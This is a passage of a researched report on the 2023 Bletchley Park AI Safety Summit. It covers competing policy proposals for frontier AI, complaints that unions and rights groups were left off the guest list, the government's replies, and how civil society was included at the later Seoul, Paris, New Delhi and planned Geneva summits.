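The strongest demands came from the Ditchley Park meeting that Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio had convened with Russell and others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the companies that develop frontier systems. They also wanted governments to define red lines. Developers would have to show regulators that a model would not cross them, and all copies of any model that did would have to be shut down immediately.

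They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Some press coverage rounded the developers' share down to 30 per cent.

Four of the 19 signatories of the Ditchley statement worked at Chinese institutions. One of them, Yi Zeng, said in his closing remarks at Bletchley that every country should have an AI safety institute and that the institutes should work as a network, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, two GovAI researchers and Sana Khareghani, the policy lead of Responsible AI UK, also signed the statement. Responsible AI UK signed the communique a day after the statement's release.

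### Between the two

Martin's "securo-pragmatists" reject the idea of a single problem called AI safety. He argued that disruption to jobs, disinformation and human control of military systems need completely different responses. He took one general principle from cyber security, that systems should be secure by design and that the people who make and run them should be liable when they are not. He placed his group closer to the optimists than to those who fear extinction, but added that even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk. He saw the dispute as one about how to divide limited effort.

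Mozilla's letter of 31 October was about who should be able to obtain and study the models, and it called for openness as well as safety. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Scientific American. Meta gave away its Llama 2 model and argued that doing so improved safety. Brakel wanted to restrict open models above certain levels of capability, because criminals could obtain them and adapt them for attacks. Kak was concerned about the hold of a few companies. Openness can weaken that hold, but it was also the business strategy of Meta, one of the largest of those companies.

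### Does attention to future risks crowd out present ones?

Time spent discussing catastrophe at a two-day meeting leaves less time for present harms. Givens and others also feared that, beyond the summit, talk of catastrophe would slow the laws needed to address those harms.

Martin cites as a precedent the warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that governments gave in good faith a decade or two ago. The catastrophe hardly materialised, and in the meantime governments paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that allowed data theft, intimidation and the disruption of public services. This precedent shows that a misplaced fear can waste effort, but not that the fear of advanced AI is misplaced.

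Most of the evidence from 2023 suggests that the summit did not hold back work on near-term risks. *After the Summit* (2023), a paper in the University of Southampton's repository, found it "not obvious" that the meeting had slowed international efforts, which had already begun elsewhere. Two days before the summit, the White House issued an executive order that dealt with bias and the displacement of workers, and the G7 released a code of conduct for AI companies. Both support the British envoy Joe White's reply that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating other forums. But ITPro Today reported that the G7 code was entirely voluntary, and the communique's signatories wanted enforceable law. White's reply also had little relevance for the nine countries at Bletchley that, by CSIS's count, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Indonesia,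 Kenya and Nigeria.

The more immediate obstacles to regulation were economic. Later in November, after lobbying by European AI companies, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the Center for AI Safety warned that the whole law might be in jeopardy. In Britain, Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", and he held off on regulating both frontier models and existing systems. Neither case suggests that fear of extinction had replaced laws on present harms.

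According to ITPro Today, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the summit's focus by arguing that people should discuss the risks of AGI well before it is about to arrive. His company was trying to build AGI, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it, because safety research and new institutions take years. The need to start early doesn't justify giving present harms lower priority, and Hassabis himself described the two kinds of risk as equally important.

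### Agreement on testing, disagreement on companies

Several of the invited bodies rejected a choice between addressing current harms and future ones. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that safety "need not be a zero-sum game", since testing before release and clearer accountability help with many kinds of risk. Leading AI scientists made the same argument in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October, saying that present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed the communique, and Rebecca Finlay's roundtable also rejected the choice.

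Both camps wanted people outside the companies to examine models, but they disagreed about how much to leave to the developer. The two proposals that differed most on this both came from the safety side.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What follows if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Communique, Ada Lovelace Institute | Evaluators independent of industry | Sanctions from regulators, legal liability |
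| Future of Life Institute, Brakel | The company and independent auditors | A ban on deployment |
| Ditchley statement, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Independent auditors; developers must also satisfy regulators | Immediate shutdown if it crosses a red line |
| Responsible scaling policies, METR | The developer, with room for outside critique | The developer pauses until its safeguards improve |

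The communique's signatories and the safety organisations disagreed about priorities. The signatories wanted rules for every system that affects people, however simple. The safety organisations concentrated on the most capable models, and several of their proposals would apply only above a threshold of capability or computing power. A benefits algorithm like the one used in Robodebt would fall far below any such threshold.

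The two camps divided less clearly over trust in companies. Kak wanted people who represent the public to drive the conversation, because companies have a direct financial interest in its outcome. Some of the safety field worked more closely with developers. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI, as his organisation's newsletter disclosed, and Brakel's list of recommended experts included Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and a researcher at Google DeepMind. One contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the field's main policy papers, had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. But Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told TIME that she was "somewhat skeptical" of companies' promises that large benefits were just around the corner. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in companies' largest AI projects,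 which went further than any restraint in the communique.

Their remedies could also conflict. Licences for large training runs might make advanced AI safer but also protect the companies that can afford to comply, worsening the problem Kak raised. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had recognised this danger before the summit and was studying how governments could enforce rules without letting companies shape them in their own interest.

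## Who was left out, and do the complaints hold up?

The main public complaint about the guest list was an open letter to Rishi Sunak, published on 30 October 2023, a day before the list itself. In it, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British bodies coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online.

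In the letter, which the TUC released in full, the signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called civil society's involvement "selective and limited". They also objected to a closed meeting about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples of harm were losing a job because of an algorithm, being judged by postcode when applying for a loan, and being targeted by biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing.

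Their one demand was that the communities most exposed to harm, and people with a wide range of expertise, should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and did not ask Sunak to drop future risks from the discussion. They also did not propose a law or name the organisations he should have invited, which probably helped such a varied group to agree.

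The letter's most important signatories were union federations, including the American AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The human rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19 also signed. Individual signatories included Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council. The press release by Adam Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, mentions "individuals associated to" the Alan Turing Institute, not the institute itself.

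AI Now and Mozilla also signed, although both were on the guest list, so the complaint came from some invitees too. The communique's signatories, who attended the summit, likewise noted that the government had invited only a small subset of those with relevant expertise.

### Unions, rights groups and universities

The complaint about workers is correct. None of the 120 entries on the UK government's list is a trade union, though techUK, the technology industry's trade body, is on it. The multilateral organisations included the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO but not the International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments.

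The signatories did not accept the summit's scope. Officials had left mass automation to other forums and had asked for guests who had already thought about frontier models. They could have replied that unions know about workplace software and not about frontier models, but that reply would convince only someone who accepted the scope.

The complaint about human rights groups is mostly right. None of the five human rights organisations named above was on the list. The government did invite the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Council of Europe, which works mainly on human rights, attended as a multilateral body.

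On the opening day, ARTICLE 19 complained of "very few selected representatives from civil society" and hinted that the choice of guests was connected to the government's support for police use of facial recognition. The guest list gives little support to that theory, since it included the Algorithmic Justice League, which made its name by exposing bias in facial recognition. Liberty and Big Brother Watch, which campaign against police surveillance in Britain, were missing, but so were many groups that had no such dispute with the government.

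It is harder to check whether "affected communities" were left out, because the signatories did not define the term. They may have had in mind bodies like Worker Info Exchange, one of the signatories. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reported that group's latest success, an Amsterdam court ruling that Uber had failed to comply with an order to explain the automated dismissal of two drivers. The 46 bodies included researchers who study such cases, but no organisation of drivers, benefit claimants or migrants.

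People from poorer countries came mainly as government officials. The governments of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda attended, but no academic or civil society body from these seven countries was on the list. Ministers could speak about national interests, but few independent researchers or campaigners from the same countries were there to disagree with them. Ciaran Martin, who thought well of the summit, warned in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that the discussion risked looking "Anglo-American", and that governments such as Nigeria's and Brazil's would want a greater say.

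Neither Cambridge nor the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was on the list. This is the least serious gap, since universities were already the largest group among the 46 bodies, and scholars from the two may have attended for other organisations. Cambridge is an odd omission because its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on a subject close to the summit's own. Its absence therefore looks more like inconsistent selection than a preference for one side of the argument.

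### Start-ups and the large companies

In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Victor Botev of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai said that the guests were mostly world leaders and big technology companies, and that smaller firms and open-source developers went unheard. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, was disappointed that the summit had shut out much of the start-up community.

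The guest list does not support this complaint. UKTN classed 16 of the 34 technology companies on it as start-ups or scale-ups, though it noted that they tended to be older and larger ones. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mistral represented open-source developers. The founders' complaint is stronger if it concerns young companies that use AI in a particular field, such as medicine, because most of the start-ups on the list built general models or sold to the firms that did.

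Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, had answered this complaint in advance. According to UKTN, he wrote that the summit would admit only companies "building the most powerful models", and that the aim was to scrutinise them, not to "pull up the drawbridge". The government did not keep to that rule. Its list included the cyber security firm Darktrace, the chip designer ARM and the data company Palantir, none of which was known for building frontier models.

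The complaint that large companies dominated the summit is more serious, but a head count does not support it. Academia and civil society had 46 entries against 40 for industry, and a few of the 40 were non-profits or small research groups. If companies dominated, they did so through the agenda, the standing of their guests or access to the second day.

There is some evidence for the complaint that companies had too much influence over the agenda. Rachel Coldicutt (2023) recalled in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* that the government's June announcement of the summit quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society. Abigail Burke of Open Rights Group told Byline Times that companies had "a really vested interest" in moving the discussion from present harms to theoretical ones. The worry extended beyond critics of the safety agenda. Connected by Data reported that Connor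 Leahy, who runs Conjecture, an AI safety company on the guest list, warned that powerful technology firms were capturing the agenda.

This evidence shows that companies had early access and an interest in the outcome, but not that they chose the topic. Independent scientists and the Future of Life Institute were also pressing governments to discuss catastrophic risks, and some of them wanted rules that the companies would have disliked. Writing more than three weeks before the summit, Coldicutt thought the organisers had widened the invitation list beyond the original five companies. She also described how civil society had lobbied over the summer for a broader and more open event, which may partly explain the wider list.

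The guests' standing gives limited support to the complaints against the government. The companies sent people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, but several charities and think tanks also sent their heads. The guests differed in the attention they received. Sunak held a public conversation with Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, which Martin called a "silly decision". No guest from the 46 bodies is known to have had a comparable platform with the prime minister.

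The second day is the best evidence for the charge. It had its own invitation list, its main agreement was between governments and companies, and Amba Kak is the only identified civil society guest who certainly attended. She spoke that day, although Byline Times had expected ten days beforehand that civil society would have no part in it, and she used some of her speech to complain about how few others from civil society were in the room. Companies therefore had a clear advantage on the day that governments made their most practical commitments, while the first day was much more balanced.

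### How the government answered

The first of officials' two main replies to their critics was that the venue had limited space. That explains why the list had to be short, but not why it included Palantir but no union.

The second was that people without a seat had already been consulted. The UK government's account of its 24 pre-summit events lists six partners. techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and the Royal Society hosted the official "road to the summit" events. The other two partners were the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Officials also arranged roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers attended most of the 24 events, and many more people took part through online question sessions.

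The British Academy describes its 12 October event as a private roundtable on AI for the public good, whose outcomes were meant to feed into the summit's planning. The government says it invited views after it had published the summit's five objectives, and Byline Times' account suggests it published the programme the week after the roundtable. The discussion could have affected some details of the sessions, but it came too late to affect their scope.

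Officials recorded opinions they had not asked for. Participants raised bias, deepfakes, jobs and the creative industries, and some warned that complicated rules would favour technology giants over smaller firms. Others wanted the UK government to listen to the public and to social scientists. The government wrote that a point in its summary might come from a single participant, and that it could not include every view. It promised that the new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks. Beyond that, it identified no changes to the summit's programme that resulted from the events.

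The partners were also a poor substitute for the groups that were not invited. The four hosts already had seats at Bletchley, and techUK and the Founders Forum represent businesses. No union or rights group appears as a partner, though some may have attended, since the summary does not name everyone who did. The events gave the government a wider range of opinion but did not give the people who held those opinions the say in the outcome that the open letter had asked for.

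Martin acknowledged in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that the right people were obviously not all at the summit. A meeting of just over a hundred people could not represent the whole debate. But he found a "wide range of expert views" from across the world and a better gender balance than at most technology events. He attended the first day, and the disagreements he describes between those who feared extinction, optimists and pragmatists support his claim about the range of views. However, his defence does not address the letter's main point, because a summit can include many kinds of expert and still have nobody who is accountable to the workers or communities they study.

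### Where the others met

Many people who were not going to Bletchley met in London the same week. Coldicutt's organisation, Promising Trouble, held the AI and Society Forum on 31 October for campaigners and others without a large institution behind them. About 150 people came to 18 sessions on subjects such as automation in education, AI at borders, labour organising and global inequality, according to Coldicutt (2023), *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, joined them for a side conversation. In one session, participants set out to write an alternative agenda for the summit. The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, organised a separate "People's AI Summit".

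The AI Fringe, a week of events mostly at the British Library, was less of a protest. Its organisers wanted to complement the summit with public discussion of a wider range of subjects. It opened the debate to more people, but ten of its 24 listed partners were also on the Bletchley guest list, including Google DeepMind, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

That week, Connected by Data also ran the People's Panel on AI, made up of 11 members of the public chosen at random to be broadly representative. They spent four days attending Fringe sessions, questioning experts and trying out AI tools. They agreed on seven recommendations, including a global governing body with citizens on it, help for workers to retrain (perhaps through a fund paid for by employers), and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong.

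Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* credits the open letter with strengthening the civil society guests at the summit and forcing politicians to address the role of workers. It counts more than 50 media appearances in a week, so the letter did draw attention. The claim about politicians has less support, because the government neither added a union to the guest list nor changed the second day. techUK invited panel members to speak at its digital ethics conference, which gave them an industry audience, but there is no sign that the government adopted their recommendations.

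### From Seoul to Geneva

The next summit, in Seoul, was smaller, but later hosts admitted far more people. For Seoul, the table draws on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and Concordia AI. For the later meetings, it uses Alanoca and Okolo (2026), *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, and Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

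| Summit | Participants | Academic and civil society access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 | 46 bodies listed, UK government | Separate invitation list for the second day |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No figure | 9 bodies listed, UK government; 10 invited, Concordia AI | Invitation only |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000, Alanoca and Okolo | Seats on a steering committee and in working groups, Hickok and colleagues | Limited entry to the main summit |
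| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000, Alanoca and Okolo | Open to the public, with civil society sessions in the programme, Hickok and colleagues | No civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech |

Seoul was a step backwards for most of the groups that had complained. Six of the nine bodies on the list had also been on Bletchley's, and none of the nine was a union or a human rights organisation. Companies and their associations had 18 entries. Those who did get in had a real chance to speak, however. Brian Tse of Concordia AI addressed the ministers' session and called for international agreement on "red lines" (risks that no country should tolerate) and for continuous testing to show when a model was approaching them.

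The Paris summit included some of the people Bletchley left out. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, which signed the 2023 open letter, warned there that AI could become another "engine of inequality". The summit's declaration covered labour markets and the concentration of market power, two of the letter's subjects. Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States did not. Hickok and colleagues judged that the working groups varied in their impact.

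The New Delhi summit had by far the largest attendance and was the first summit not to require an invitation. Civil society groups ran sessions within the official programme, and the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes a project that paid for four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel there. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day heads of state and technology executives gathered for Narendra Modi's speech. According to Alanoca and Okolo, Alondra Nelson, who had been at Bletchley, pointed out this contradiction on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. She also noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

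Many close observers thought the crowds had made little difference to the summit's decisions. Hickok and colleagues, who helped to organise some of the civil society events, found that organisers increasingly asked such groups to speak but seldom let them set the agenda. More than 90 countries supported the declaration, but it did not address human rights or create a way to check whether governments kept their promises. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), Amnesty International complained that strong engagement with civil society had been "woefully absent from the start". The hosts presented the summit as a platform for developing countries, but CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* reported that organisers had largely sidelined African campaigners, academics and business leaders, and that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration.

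These critics stand to gain if groups like their own get more influence, but the exclusion from the leaders' day is a fact, and it fits a longer pattern. *Reframing Impact*, which AI Now Institute wrote for the New Delhi summit, observed that the second day of these meetings had consistently gone to closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society guests. On this evidence, larger attendance did not bring more influence. At Bletchley, people from the 46 bodies chaired half of the first day's roundtables. That was a more direct role than most of the 600,000 attendees had in New Delhi, though it went to a small and mostly Western group.

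Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and it began its preparations with consultation. In April 2026, at the government's invitation, ICT4Peace (2026) held a workshop for 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society to discuss the summit's objectives. Attendance was by invitation, but the organisers also took written submissions through an open call and sent the results to the Swiss government (Digital Watch, *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). In August, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and further consultations open to civil society.

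This is a better order than in 2023, when the British government set its objectives first and asked for views afterwards. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and many visitors from poorer countries will need visas, which may keep some people away. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to support those participants and let civil society help design the agenda. The published plans provide for consultation, but they do not yet guarantee either of those things or a place in the room with the leaders.
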